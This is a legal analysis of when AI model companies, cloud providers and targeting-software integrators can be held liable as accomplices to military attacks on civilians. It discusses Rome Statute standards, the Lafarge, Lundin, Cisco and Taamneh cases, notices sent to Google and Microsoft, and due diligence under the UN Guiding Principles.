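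The cloud company built a private system to the brigade's specification to store recordings of phone calls. In March a UN inquiry reported that the commanders were using recorded calls to find families of that ethnic group and bomb them at home. The same month, one of the company's engineers confirmed in a memorandum that the recordings were on its servers. The sales director read the report and the memorandum, and in May he renewed the contract for two years and sold the brigade more storage.

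The third company, an integrator, makes the tool that ranks houses as targets. An officer wrote to its engineers that the brigade wanted "whole families, not fighters" and asked them to move houses up the list at the hours when everyone was home, and the engineers adjusted the ranking that afternoon.

| Who is accused | Purpose: Article 25(3)(c) | Knowledge of a group's intention: Article 25(3)(d) | Knowledge: Yugoslavia and Sierra Leone tribunals |
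|---|---|---|---|
| Model company's chief executive | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Cloud company's sales director | Probably not liable on the ordinary reading; arguably liable on the 2016 reading | Probably liable | Probably liable |
| Integrator's engineers | Probably liable | Liable | Liable |

The chief executive is not liable as an accomplice under any of these standards, because she did not know. The model was useful to the commanders, and a stricter sign-up process might have stopped the clerk, but none of the standards makes someone an accomplice for being careless.

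The outcome of the sales director's case depends on which standard the court applies. On the ordinary reading of "purpose", a court would probably acquit him, because he wanted a commission and nothing suggests that he wanted anyone dead. His state of mind would probably be enough for liability on the 2016 reading, because he meant to provide the storage, meant it to be useful to the brigade, and knew what would follow. Under the knowledge standards, his remaining defence is that he doubted the warnings. He could say that the UN had been wrong before, or that the commanders had promised to stop. A court would look at how he responded to the warnings, and it would help him a great deal if he had inquired seriously and received a reassuring answer. Under the short-lived specific direction test, a court would probably acquit him, because the recordings also helped the brigade fight the rebels.

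The engineers would have difficulty defending themselves under any standard. They might say that their purpose was to satisfy a customer, but the officer had told them what the change was for, and it had no other use. If the officer had only asked for a longer list, and the engineers knew that one in eight houses on it would be wrong, the result could be different, because they would have known of a risk of error but not that the commanders meant to kill families.

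### Ordinary business and the neutrality argument

Defence lawyers often describe a supplier's conduct as neutral. An electricity company that supplies a barracks and a baker who delivers its bread both know that the soldiers there may commit crimes, and both make some small contribution. If knowledge and any contribution were enough for liability, the lawyers argue, many ordinary businesses would be accomplices. Many criminal lawyers, particularly in Germany, think the law should treat everyday transactions differently when the seller offers the same thing to everyone on the same terms.

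Ngaïssona's lawyers argued that some of the money he gave was closer to humanitarian aid than to financing a war. The judges applied the elements in the Statute and added no special rule for neutral acts. Heinze thinks they should have qualified the test, and uses the reasoning of a dissenting judge, Kovács, to illustrate the danger of making marginal help criminal. Heinze also points out that the ICC takes only cases of sufficient gravity, which suggests that the help should have to reach some level of seriousness.

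The neutrality argument is convincing for the model company and weak for the other two. The model company sold everyone the same access, which is about as neutral as commerce gets. The cloud company built something for one customer, the brigade, and renewed the deal after reading what the brigade was doing with it. By then it was no longer treating the brigade like everyone else. A French court convicted the cement maker Lafarge of financing terrorism, in a judgment covered in the next section. IFHV, a research institute in Bochum, published an analysis arguing that the case exposes the limits of the neutrality defence.

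A related defence is that the supplier contributed nothing because the customer could have obtained the service elsewhere and the crime would have happened anyway. The Israeli unit that lost its Microsoft storage, for example, reportedly planned to move to Amazon. Criminal law generally rejects this defence, since a getaway driver is guilty even if other drivers were available. The tribunals consider what effect the help had and do not require proof that the crime would have failed without it. A court could still find that a replaceable service had only a small effect. That finding is more likely for spare storage than for a ranking tool that engineers had spent months fitting to one army's data.

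Defendants can also argue on policy grounds that if a campaign group's letter is enough to put a company on notice, any party to a war could try to cut off its enemy's suppliers by publishing accusations, and cautious companies would drop customers who are fighting lawfully. Courts should therefore require a warning to be credible and specific. A court can distinguish a UN inquiry that gives dates and places from a petition, though companies may not be able to predict its decision with confidence.

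### Deliberate ignorance

Scharf and Bazzy worry that a knowledge standard encourages developers to avoid learning how their own systems behave. Cloud contracts can also keep providers ignorant, because a company that promises never to look at its customer's files will seldom know anything incriminating about them.

English and American courts treat a person who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it as if he knew it. The Rome Statute has no such rule, and the ICC's requirement of near certainty leaves little room for one. The difference may be smaller in practice, because judges may infer actual knowledge from circumstances. The Hamburg court convicted Weinbacher, who never admitted to knowing anything, based on what a man in his position must have seen.

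Wilful blindness usually requires a real suspicion and a deliberate decision not to check, so it matters why a provider cannot see what its customers are doing. Encrypting every customer's files protects hospitals and journalists, and a court would be very unlikely to treat it as wilful blindness. Agreeing to special terms that prevent the provider from monitoring one military customer looks worse if an internal assessment has already warned of abuse. An executive who receives a detailed report and tells staff not to open it is the worst of the three cases, and the only one that comes close to the usual definition.

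### Proposals to change the rules

Some scholars would drop the mental requirement for AI and impose strict liability, under which causing the harm is enough. Scharf and Bazzy object that this would remove fault from crimes that carry great moral blame. It would also require a new treaty and an amendment to the Rome Statute, and they doubt that governments would currently agree to either. A milder proposal is to punish negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Coco observes that this could cover people who design or deploy AI systems without enough caution, but international criminal law has deliberately set a higher threshold.

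Others have tried to revive joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine of the Yugoslavia tribunal that in its widest form made members of a criminal plan liable for further crimes they could have foreseen. The ICC has not adopted it, and the court that tried the Khmer Rouge leaders in Cambodia held that its widest form was not part of customary law in the 1970s. Coco adds that the doctrine would not help where only a machine had acted, because it still requires someone to have committed a crime.

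Scharf and Bazzy prefer to extend the existing law on accomplices. They would have judges treat a decision-support system as a "digital co-perpetrator", an unindicted participant in the crime, and treat the people around it as accessories. Programmers, procurement officers, operators and commanders could all be liable if they knowingly contributed to a system that made unlawful attacks more likely. They build on Katanga's case, which they read as resting on his conscious participation in a structure of violence with foreseeable results. The appeal of this approach is that it would assign responsibility according to influence. When an officer spends 20 seconds on each name, the people who set the threshold arguably have more influence over who is killed than the officer does.

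Scharf and Bazzy's proposal does not fill the gap it targets, because a machine cannot have a guilty mind, and calling it a co-perpetrator does not create the crime that an accessory must assist. Article 25(3)(d), on which they rely, refers to a group of persons. They also read the Katanga judgment generously. The judges required that Katanga knew of the group's intention to commit the crimes, and they acquitted him of complicity in rape and sexual slavery because those crimes had not been part of the common purpose. This test is much stricter than one of foreseeable risk. At one point Scharf and Bazzy would extend liability to people who "should have known", which is a negligence standard and is hard to reconcile with their own criticism of strict liability.

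A more modest approach would leave the rules as they are and use Article 25(3)(d) for the cases it already fits, such as the sales director's. It would need a prosecutor willing to charge a businessperson, which no ICC prosecutor has yet done over a sale to an army. Specialists have begun to discuss the issue. ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices* (2026), an October post on the organization's blog, considers whether providers of AI targeting systems could face liability under the Rome Statute.

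## Suing or prosecuting companies in national courts

No court has yet held an AI model company or a cloud provider liable for an attack. If one does, it will almost certainly be a national court, because neither international court in The Hague can hear cases against companies. Many countries allow prosecutors to charge companies as well as their managers, and nearly all allow injured people to sue companies for damages.

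A prosecutor can search offices and seize emails, but must prove a crime and may not want to charge a firm that supplies the government's own army. A victim's family can sue over negligence, which is not enough to convict an accomplice, but usually cannot demand the company's documents until a judge allows the case to proceed. Most American suits against suppliers have ended before any court heard evidence about what the supplier did.

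### Lafarge and complicity by knowledge

Lafarge, a French cement maker that has since merged with the Swiss group Holcim, kept a plant in north-eastern Syria running after the civil war reached it and other French companies had left. In 2013 and 2014 it paid nearly €5.6 million to three armed groups, including Islamic State, to let its trucks and workers pass. On 13 April 2026 the Paris Criminal Court convicted the company of financing terrorism and breaching international sanctions. Justice Info's *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026) reports that the judges sentenced the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison and fined the company €1.125 million for the terrorism offence, the legal maximum.

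Under French law, a person finances terrorism by providing money that they intend or know terrorists will use for attacks. The prosecutor does not have to trace a payment to a particular attack. Lafarge's lawyers argued that the armed groups had extorted the company. The judges replied that Lafarge had been free to close the plant and had gained from the arrangement, which also reduced competition from Turkish cement. A court could respond similarly to a provider that keeps serving a customer after learning of its crimes. However, the offence concerns money for terrorists and would not normally cover selling storage or software to a state's army.

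French investigators have also pursued Lafarge for complicity in crimes against humanity, which matters more to technology suppliers. According to Eurojust's *National Jurisprudence summary*, they charged the company in 2018 and an appeal court quashed the charge. The Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, overturned that ruling in its *Decision* (2021). The judges held that someone is an accomplice if they know that others are committing crimes against humanity, or are about to, and make those crimes easier. An accomplice does not have to belong to the criminal organisation or share its aims.

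In a statement that the campaign site Mines and Communities reproduced, the judges added that knowingly paying millions to an organisation "whose purpose is exclusively criminal" is enough, even if the payer is only doing business. French law is therefore closer to the Yugoslavia tribunal's knowledge standard than to the purpose test in the Rome Statute. Knowledge was easy to prove in the case of Islamic State, because anyone who paid it knew what it did, but it is harder to prove when the customer is an army, which also fights lawfully.

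The complicity investigation was still open in April 2026, almost eight years after it began, according to ECCHR's *Lafarge convicted of financing terrorism in Syria* (2026). ECCHR, a legal campaign group in Berlin, filed the complaint in 2016 with the French group Sherpa and former Lafarge employees. The terrorism convictions are not final because Lafarge and eight co-defendants have appealed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France* (2026).

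More than 190 former employees joined the French case but have received nothing, because the judges ruled that terrorist financing harms the public interest and not individuals. Crimes against humanity have identifiable victims, so a trial on the complicity charge would give the employees a better claim. The fine was also small for a multinational. Lafarge agreed to pay about $778 million when it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022 over some of the same payments.

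French judges have also applied complicity law to a technology company, Amesys. In 2021 they placed it under formal investigation for complicity in torture because it had sold internet-surveillance equipment to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. The case is closer to a cloud provider's position than Lafarge's is, because Amesys supplied equipment rather than money.

### The Lundin trial in Sweden

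Swedish prosecutors charged two oil executives in 2021 with helping Sudan's army commit war crimes. Their company, Lundin Oil, had searched for oil in southern Sudan during the civil war. The prosecutors allege that Ian Lundin, who chaired the company, and Alex Schneiter, a senior manager, asked Sudan's government to make its forces responsible for security around the drilling area. They allege that both men knew this would mean attacks on civilians. Sudanese troops and allied militias bombed and burned villages in the area between 1999 and 2003. Both men deny the charges. Their trial opened in Stockholm in September 2023, with hearings planned into 2026, and either side can appeal the district court's judgment.

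Swedish law does not treat a company as an offender, but a court can impose a corporate fine and confiscate the profits of the crime. The prosecutors asked for a fine of 3 million kronor and the confiscation of well over 1 billion kronor from the company that succeeded Lundin Oil. Confiscation would be the greater risk for a cloud provider because it grows with the value of the contract, while the maximum fine in the Lafarge case did not depend on the company's earnings.

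Swedish courts also accept that a person acts with intent if he recognises a real risk of a result and is indifferent to whether it happens, a standard less favourable to suppliers than near certainty. A sales manager who had read a credible report of crimes and renewed the contract without further thought might meet it.

Swedish courts can try war crimes committed abroad by foreigners, and in 2022 the Supreme Court allowed the case against Schneiter, a Swiss citizen living outside Sweden, to proceed. But prosecutors had needed the government's permission to charge him, which it gave in 2018. A government asked to approve charges against executives of Microsoft or Google would have to consider its relations with the United States.

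The allegations also differ from anything in the public record about AI providers. According to the prosecutors, the company asked for the military operations that led to the crimes. A cloud company normally responds to an army's requests, which makes it harder to argue that it influenced what the army did.

### The Alien Tort Statute and Cisco v. Doe

In the United States, foreign victims of atrocities relied for four decades on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which allows federal courts to hear a foreigner's claim for a wrong "committed in violation of the law of nations". Lawyers seldom used it until 1980, when an appeals court allowed a Paraguayan family to sue a police official over torture. In 2004 the Supreme Court accepted in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* that judges might allow claims for breaches of a few modern rules as widely accepted as the ban on piracy had been in 1789.

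The Court then narrowed the statute, as Cope (2026) recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Deals Final Blow to Corporate Human Rights Accountability*. In 2013 it excluded violations that took place entirely abroad. In 2018 it excluded foreign companies as defendants, and in 2021 it held that ordinary corporate decisions made in the United States did not connect a case closely enough to the country for the statute to apply. American technology companies remained exposed to lawsuits, according to Batt (2026) in *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse*, because they are not foreign and their engineers can support persecution overseas from Silicon Valley.

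The test case was a 2011 suit against Cisco by members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government suppresses. They alleged that Cisco built Golden Shield, a surveillance system that the police used to find, detain and torture believers. They claimed that Cisco developed the software at its California offices specially for the Chinese authorities (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, 2026). According to Batt, they also alleged that Cisco marketed it as useful in the crackdown and called the movement's members "viruses" in internal documents.

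A trial judge dismissed the case against Cisco in 2014, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived it in *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023). The judges required only that a company know its help contributes to abuses, and they held that a technology's legitimate police uses do not protect a company that knowingly facilitates abuses. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which supported the plaintiffs, explained the ruling's importance in *Google and Amazon* and used it to warn the two companies about their work for Israel.

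In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, decided on 23 June 2026, a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges may not create any new claims under the Alien Tort Statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's main reasons were that suits over violations of international law risk interfering with foreign policy, and that the Constitution leaves it to Congress to decide who may sue. She called the cases in which judges could safely create such claims "a null set". Since the plaintiffs had no claim for the torture itself, they had none against Cisco for assisting it. The Court left untouched only claims for three eighteenth-century wrongs: piracy, violations of safe conducts and offences against ambassadors.

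The Supreme Court voted six to three on the Alien Tort Statute, according to Reuters' *U.S. Supreme Court ends suit alleging Cisco helped China pursue Falun Gong* (2026). It also ruled, eight to one, that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 does not cover people who aid and abet torture. That law had never applied to companies, but it had let victims sue individual executives. Batt thinks the prospect of personal liability may have influenced the people who sign such contracts.

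The justices did not decide whether Cisco had done what the plaintiffs alleged, or whether a supplier must act with purpose or only with knowledge to be liable. Appeals courts had disagreed on the second question, which no longer matters under the Alien Tort Statute. In 2009 the federal appeals court in New York required purpose when it rejected a suit against Talisman Energy, another oil company that had operated in Sudan during the civil war.

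The Cisco ruling soon ended a case that plaintiffs had already won. In 2024 a jury ordered CACI, an American military contractor, to pay $42 million to three Iraqis over their torture at Abu Ghraib prison. The Fourth Circuit, an appeals court in Virginia, upheld the verdict in March 2026 but reversed it that August because of Cisco, in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026). According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026), the plaintiffs had argued that their case fit within the surviving claim for piracy because CACI had sought profit, acted cruelly and had no sovereign's authority for what it did. The judges rejected this argument. If interrogators' employers cannot be sued under the statute for torture, neither can a company that supplied software from another continent.

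EarthRights (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs in such cases, objects to descriptions of Cisco as the end of human-rights suits against companies. It correctly points out that the decision does not forbid claims on other legal grounds, though most of those grounds are harder to use. The Alien Tort Statute had helped plaintiffs mainly through the threat of a trial. Few won a final judgment, but the Supreme Court noted that many more had obtained large settlements.

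### Twitter v. Taamneh and services open to everyone

*Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) concerned the Anti-Terrorism Act, which allows American victims of international terrorism to sue. Congress amended it in 2016 to cover anyone who aids and abets an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". After an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. They argued that the companies had known for years that the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and that the companies' algorithms had recommended its posts.

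The Supreme Court rejected the claim unanimously. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in another person's wrong. He described the companies' relationship with Islamic State, which they had treated like their billions of other users, as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". Their algorithms matched any content with any user likely to want it. The claim rested mainly on the companies' failure to remove the group, and the justices found that they had no legal duty to do so. The justices compared the platforms with mobile phones and email, whose providers do not become accomplices when criminals use them.

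Under this reasoning, a person who gives direct and unusual help to an attack may be liable with less proof that he meant to take part, while someone who supplies a routine service to the public must have done much more to be liable. In 2025 the Court applied the same approach to gun makers. Mexico had argued that the manufacturers knew some dealers were supplying traffickers and kept selling to those dealers. The justices unanimously held that this did not amount to aiding and abetting the dealers' crimes.

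A model company that sells everyone the same access can make nearly all of this argument, and its failure to screen a customer more carefully is an omission. The reasoning binds only American judges, but it is persuasive in any country whose law distinguishes taking part in a wrong from being indifferent to it.

It offers less protection to a provider that makes special arrangements for an army. Anthropic built a separate version of Claude for government use, Microsoft approved or refused emergency requests individually after the Hamas attack of 2023, and OpenAI promised to keep employees with security clearances involved. None of this is criminal, but these relationships are hard to call passive. A provider that assigns staff to watch for misuse also learns more, which weakens any later claim of indifference. The provider's best defense would be that it stopped the misuse it found.

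The Court did accept that a company might be liable for providing routine services in an unusual way or for selling especially dangerous goods to a terrorist group. In Cisco, it cited Taamneh to explain that aiding and abetting can include help from people several steps removed from the wrongdoer. An AI or cloud provider's distance from an attack is therefore not a complete defence under laws that expressly impose aiding-and-abetting liability.

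### What plaintiffs can still use in American courts

After Cisco, these are the main legal options in the United States when an attack abroad injures people. Only the Justice Department can use the last one.

| Law | Who can bring a case | Whether a company that only helped can be liable | Main limit in a case about an army's strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien Tort Statute | Foreign nationals | No | Only three historical wrongs remain |
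| Torture Victim Protection Act | Victims of torture or extrajudicial killing, or their representatives | No, and it never covered companies | Covers only acts under a foreign government's authority |
| Anti-Terrorism Act | US nationals, their estates and heirs | Yes, for knowing and substantial assistance | Helpers are liable only for attacks by designated terrorist organisations, and acts of war are excluded |
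| State or foreign tort law | Anyone injured | Yes, under many such laws | Short time limits and the defences available to military contractors |
| War Crimes Act | Federal prosecutors | Yes, as an accessory | The government must choose to prosecute |

The Anti-Terrorism Act is ill-suited to cases against companies that supply ordinary armies, because the United States seldom lists part of a state's armed forces as a terrorist organisation. Iran's Revolutionary Guards are an exception. Federal prosecutors have hardly ever used the War Crimes Act, and charging an American company over an American strike would require the government to first accuse its own forces of a war crime.

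That leaves tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence and battery. The Cisco plaintiffs also sued under California law for assault, battery and false imprisonment. They now argue that the Alien Tort Statute still allows federal courts to hear these claims, because the Supreme Court abolished only the claims that judges had created. Cisco replies that this would revive in another form what the Court rejected. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026), whose author joined a brief for the plaintiffs, says their reading of the statute's text is obviously right. The parties filed their briefs on 2 September, and the appeals court had not ruled when the post appeared that month. If the plaintiffs lose, similar claims will mostly have to go to state courts.

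Plaintiffs can also ask an American court to apply the law of the country where the harm took place. Batt cites a 2024 case in which a Florida jury found the banana company Chiquita liable under Colombian law for financing a paramilitary group that had killed the plaintiffs' relatives. The families did not have to uncover the payments themselves because Chiquita had pleaded guilty in 2007 to paying the group, whereas no AI provider has made such an admission.

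State tort claims also expire quickly. Courts had generally allowed ten years for claims under the Alien Tort Statute, but California allows two years for most personal-injury and wrongful-death claims, and Washington, Microsoft's home state, allows three. Unless an exception applies, such as the one for children, California's deadline has passed for people injured in Gaza in late 2023. A family from Minab would have until February 2028 to sue there.

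Ukrainian civilians are testing tort-style claims against technology suppliers. In *Kovalenko v. Ubiquiti*, people allegedly injured or displaced by Russian drone attacks are suing a New York maker of networking equipment in a federal court in New York. They allege that it supplied communications infrastructure that supported Russia's battlefield command network, according to the law firm Littler's *Corporate Human Rights Liability in U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War*. Soon after the plaintiffs filed the case, Littler thought it could lead to more technology suits over the war. Other Ukrainians had already sued Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments in a Texas state court in December 2025, claiming that the companies had negligently allowed their chips to reach Russian weapons makers.

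Ubiquiti has an obvious defense under Taamneh, since a radio link made for offices and farms is a general-purpose product. But the plaintiffs have one advantage that people suing over Gaza or Iran would lack, because US sanctions and export controls have severely restricted sales to Russia since 2022. A company that knew its equipment was reaching Russian units despite these rules could not easily describe the trade as ordinary business. By contrast, Microsoft's contracts with Israel and Anthropic's with the Pentagon were, as far as anyone has shown, legal sales to customers that the US government wanted them to serve.

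### The notices to Microsoft and Google

Campaigners who believe that cloud companies are complicit in Israeli crimes have so far mostly written letters to them. In December 2025 a coalition of legal groups formally notified Microsoft that its Israeli contracts might expose it to liability. Several of the groups sent a second warning on 7 December 2026, the evening before Microsoft's annual shareholder meeting. According to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026), they want Microsoft to end any service that may contribute to violations, commission an independent investigation of all its Israeli government contracts, and publish the full findings of its review of Unit 8200, which they say it promised to do.

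Before the first notice, Microsoft had already gone further than its competitors by switching off some of the unit's subscriptions in September 2025. The coalition nonetheless accuses it of "an unacceptable lack of urgency and transparency". After a year, the groups sent another letter instead of suing.

The Abolitionist Law Center sent its *Notice of Exposure to Liability for Involvement in Grave Human Rights Violations* (2026) to the heads of Google and Google Cloud on 19 May. The letter alleges that Google's cloud storage, facial recognition and AI helped Israel to commit genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity in Gaza. Much of it is an attempt to prove knowledge, citing orders of the International Court of Justice, the International Criminal Court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, UN reports, and years of protests by Google's own staff.

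These sources would make it hard for Google's executives to say they had never heard the accusations. They are weaker proof that Google knew its services were helping with a particular crime. The arrest warrants, for example, partly concern starvation, which has no obvious connection with cloud storage. The lawyers also overstate one of the sources, writing that the International Court of Justice found it plausible that Israel was committing genocide. Joan Donoghue, the court's president at the time, later explained that the judges had found only that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide.

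The evidence from inside Google is stronger. According to the notice, before Google signed the Nimbus contract, consultants advised its executives to withhold certain tools from the Israeli military because of the risk of abuse. Google also agreed to "Adjusted Terms of Service" for this customer, in place of the standard terms that forbid harmful uses. During the war, employees allegedly passed on urgent Israeli requests for more AI access, partly because they feared the military would turn to a competitor. If a court accepted these claims, Google could not say that it had treated Israel like any other customer, and equal treatment was the core of the platforms' defence in Taamneh.

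The notice mixes these points with much weaker ones. One complaint is that Israeli forces used Google Photos to identify faces, but anyone can use Google Photos. Others are that Google ran Israeli government advertisements and switched off live traffic data on its maps of Israel and Gaza before the ground invasion. A court would probably consider each service separately, because a company can be an accomplice through one and not another.

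The lawyers had relied on the Alien Tort Statute, the Torture Victim Protection Act and the March ruling against CACI, but five weeks after they sent the letter, the Supreme Court's decision in Cisco undermined all three. Their remaining legal grounds are state tort law, criminal law and European data-protection law. If Google handles Palestinians' personal data unlawfully within the reach of EU rules, regulators can fine it up to 4 per cent of its annual turnover. The lawyers put the maximum fine at more than $16 billion. Such a fine would punish a breach of privacy rather than an attack, but the regulator would not need to prove a war crime. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties used the same law in December 2025, when it asked Ireland's data regulator to investigate Microsoft's work for the Israeli military.

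Google has long said that Nimbus is not aimed at weapons or intelligence work. No suit against Google or Microsoft over these notices had become public by early December 2026. The notices may still matter in a later case, because an executive who received one cannot easily claim that nobody had raised the issue.

### The defences a provider would raise

If a family from Minab sued the companies behind the Maven targeting platform, or a family from Gaza sued a cloud provider, the family would face defences that have ended similar cases, even with good evidence that a provider's product had contributed to the strike.

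Jurisdiction is easier to establish in the United States than elsewhere, because plaintiffs can always sue a company in the state where it has its headquarters. A court in another country usually needs a local connection, such as a subsidiary or servers that handled the data. Microsoft's storage of Israeli files in the Netherlands might provide one. Batt warns that plaintiffs may also find it harder to obtain evidence from an American company when they sue it abroad.

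The political question doctrine is a greater obstacle for the Gaza family. It prevents American judges from deciding matters that the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. In 2007 an appeals court relied on it to dismiss a suit against Caterpillar, whose bulldozers the Israeli army had used to demolish Palestinian homes. One had killed Rachel Corrie, an American protester. The US government had paid for the bulldozers, so the court could not have ruled against the company without judging US foreign policy. The defence is somewhat weaker for a company that sells to Israel without American money. The notice to Google cites a federal judge who wrote in January 2024 that Israel's conduct might plausibly amount to genocide, but the judge wrote this while dismissing a case that Palestinian groups had brought against President Biden, because it raised a political question.

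The main obstacle for the Minab family would be the protection that contractors derive from the US government's immunity. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government and the makers of the ship's Aegis combat system, alleging that the system was defective. An appeals court dismissed both claims in 1992. Congress had kept the government's immunity for combat activities, and the judges reasoned that suits against its suppliers over the same combat would defeat the purpose of that immunity. A claim that a model or targeting platform misled its users would be very similar, and the companies would cite this case first.

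A supplier can also rely on the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in 1988. A company is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not. The defence suits an integrator such as Palantir better than a model company. The Pentagon may test Claude before approving it, but it is doubtful that testing a general-purpose model amounts to approving precise specifications. The warning requirement also gives a provider a legal reason to tell the military about known failure rates.

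These protections have limits. In its vacated CACI decision, the Fourth Circuit held that a contractor claiming immunity must prove that the government specifically authorised its conduct, according to Chambers' *Enemy of All Mankind* (2026). CACI's interrogators were formally under military command, but the court described a "command vacuum" in which the company's employees directed military police. Other judges may still find the court's reasoning useful. A contractor whose engineers changed a targeting threshold on their own initiative would have a weaker claim to immunity than one that followed an officer's written order.

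Suppliers to foreign governments have less protection. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sold spyware that its government customers used against WhatsApp users. When WhatsApp sued, NSO argued that it shared those governments' immunity. An appeals court rejected the argument in 2021, and NSO later lost the case. WhatsApp had its own engineers and records of the intrusion, and its claims concerned hacking, not an armed attack.

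The US government can also intervene in a private suit and claim the state secrets privilege, which keeps out evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. If the case cannot proceed without that evidence, the judge dismisses it. In 2010 an appeals court dismissed a suit on this ground against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary that had allegedly planned flights for the CIA's secret transfers of prisoners. The vote was six to five, and the court did not decide whether the allegations were true. Any logs of what officers asked Claude about the school in Minab would almost certainly be classified.

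A family that overcame all these defences would still have to prove causation. It would need to show that the army used the defendant's product in that strike, that the product's error or assistance contributed to the deaths, and that the officers' own decision did not break the chain of causation. The Gaza family might prove that a cloud provider stored millions of phone calls, but not that anyone consulted a particular recording before bombing the family's house. Under aiding-and-abetting law, it could argue that the storage helped a whole campaign of unlawful strikes, but it would first have to prove that such a campaign existed. A negligence claim does not require a crime, so it could cover an honest mistake caused by a bad summary, if the family could identify the mistake.

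## Due diligence standards for companies

Due diligence means checking how a business might harm other people and acting on the results. Due diligence standards apply when a company is deciding whether to take on a customer, whereas lawsuits and prosecutions start after an attack and usually depend on evidence that the victims cannot get. No court enforces the main standard directly, but complaint bodies, legislators and litigants have all used parts of it.

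### Assess, act, track, report

The main standard is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which John Ruggie drafted and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. It covers companies of every size and sector but creates no new obligations in international law. Under the principles, a company should publish a human rights policy that its top management has approved. It should then assess the harms it may be involved in, act on what it finds, track whether its response works, and report on it.

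If a defence ministry asks a cloud company to store and search intercepted phone calls, the company should identify who might be harmed, starting with the people on the recordings, and how, for example through an arrest or air strike based on a misheard call. It should normally consult those people. Where secrecy makes this impossible, it may consult independent experts and human rights groups instead. It should repeat the assessment before major decisions and when conditions change, such as when the ministry goes to war. A company with many customers may start with those most likely to do severe harm, including armies at war.

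To act on its due diligence findings, a company has to give someone the authority and budget to change the project. The commentary on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights recommends starting due diligence before the contract is final, because the contract's terms can raise or lower the risk. Google and Amazon reportedly promised under Project Nimbus not to suspend Israel's access, which would mean they gave up their strongest remedy for abuse in advance.

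Tracking requires indicators and feedback from outside the company. The cloud company could record which of the ministry's requests its staff refused and compare the dates of large storage purchases with reports of civilian deaths. A company whose work carries a risk of severe harm should also report formally, in enough detail for outsiders to judge its response. It may withhold legitimate commercial secrets, but when the customer is a military, that exception could cover most of what outsiders would want to know.

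### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

A company's responsibility for a harm depends on its role. It causes the harm if its own activity brings the harm about, and it contributes if it helps or encourages someone else to cause it. If a customer does harm with the company's product and the company has not contributed, the harm is still "directly linked" to the company. The table applies these categories to an AI model company.

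| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | It trains a public model on intercepted calls, and the model reveals private conversations | Stop, and provide a remedy |
| Contributing | It tunes a model to nominate targets faster, knowing that many nominations are wrong | Stop its own part, press the customer to stop the rest, and help with the remedy |
| Directly linked | Officers use its standard model, inside another company's platform, to prepare an unlawful strike | Press the customer to change, and consider leaving if that fails |

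*Practical Meaning of Involvement* (2017), a paper by the law firm Debevoise and the consultancy Enodo, explains that a company that contributes to harm owes a remedy only to the extent of its contribution, and a company that is only linked to the harm owes none. So the model company in the last row could follow the Principles perfectly and still give nothing to the family of someone killed in a strike.

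That row describes the usual position of a provider whose model is one component of an integrator's targeting system, as Claude was in Palantir's Maven platform. Even if the provider has no contract with the unit that uses the platform, it is responsible for considering what that unit does, because the Principles define business relationships to include any state body directly linked to a company's products. But the link depends on actual use. If officers chose a building without consulting the model, its maker probably has no link to that strike, though the platform's maker may.

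A provider can become more involved in a harm even if its model doesn't change. For example, the integrator might report that the model often drops the word "not" when it summarises calls in one dialect. If the provider keeps supplying the model for that work without a fix or a warning, there is a strong case for calling it a contributor to any resulting harm, because it knows about the errors and could prevent some of them.

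A component supplier's leverage, meaning its ability to change a customer's conduct, is mostly indirect. The supplier can require the integrator to pass on error reports, put the original recording beside every summary, and block tasks on which the model has failed tests. It can also increase its leverage, as the Principles suggest, by joining other suppliers in asking for the same terms. These measures would not stop an imminent strike.

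*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), applies the Principles to three companies. It praises Microsoft for investigating and acting, criticises Palantir, and credits Anthropic with keeping its two restrictions despite serious consequences for the company, while noting that the military had already used its model in lethal operations. The credit is fair, but it covers only the uses Anthropic prohibited. Under the Principles, the company also had to assess the uses it allowed, including summarising intelligence and proposing targets for an officer to approve.

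### When to end a contract

A provider that finds serious abuse should first use whatever leverage it has and then try to get more. If it still cannot prevent or reduce the harm, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving might cause. In a letter to the head of the International Labour Organization, Ruggie (2016) wrote that leaving "must be an option", particularly when abuses are severe and nothing improves within a reasonable time. The Principles set no deadline, but the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company should expect to see change.

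A company may need longer to leave a "crucial" relationship, meaning one that provides something essential to its business that it cannot reasonably get elsewhere. A sole supplier of chips fits that definition better than an army that buys cloud storage. On the ordinary reading, a large contract is not crucial just because it is profitable. A company that stays while the abuse continues should be able to show what it is doing to address the abuse, and must accept the resulting damage to its reputation, finances or legal position.

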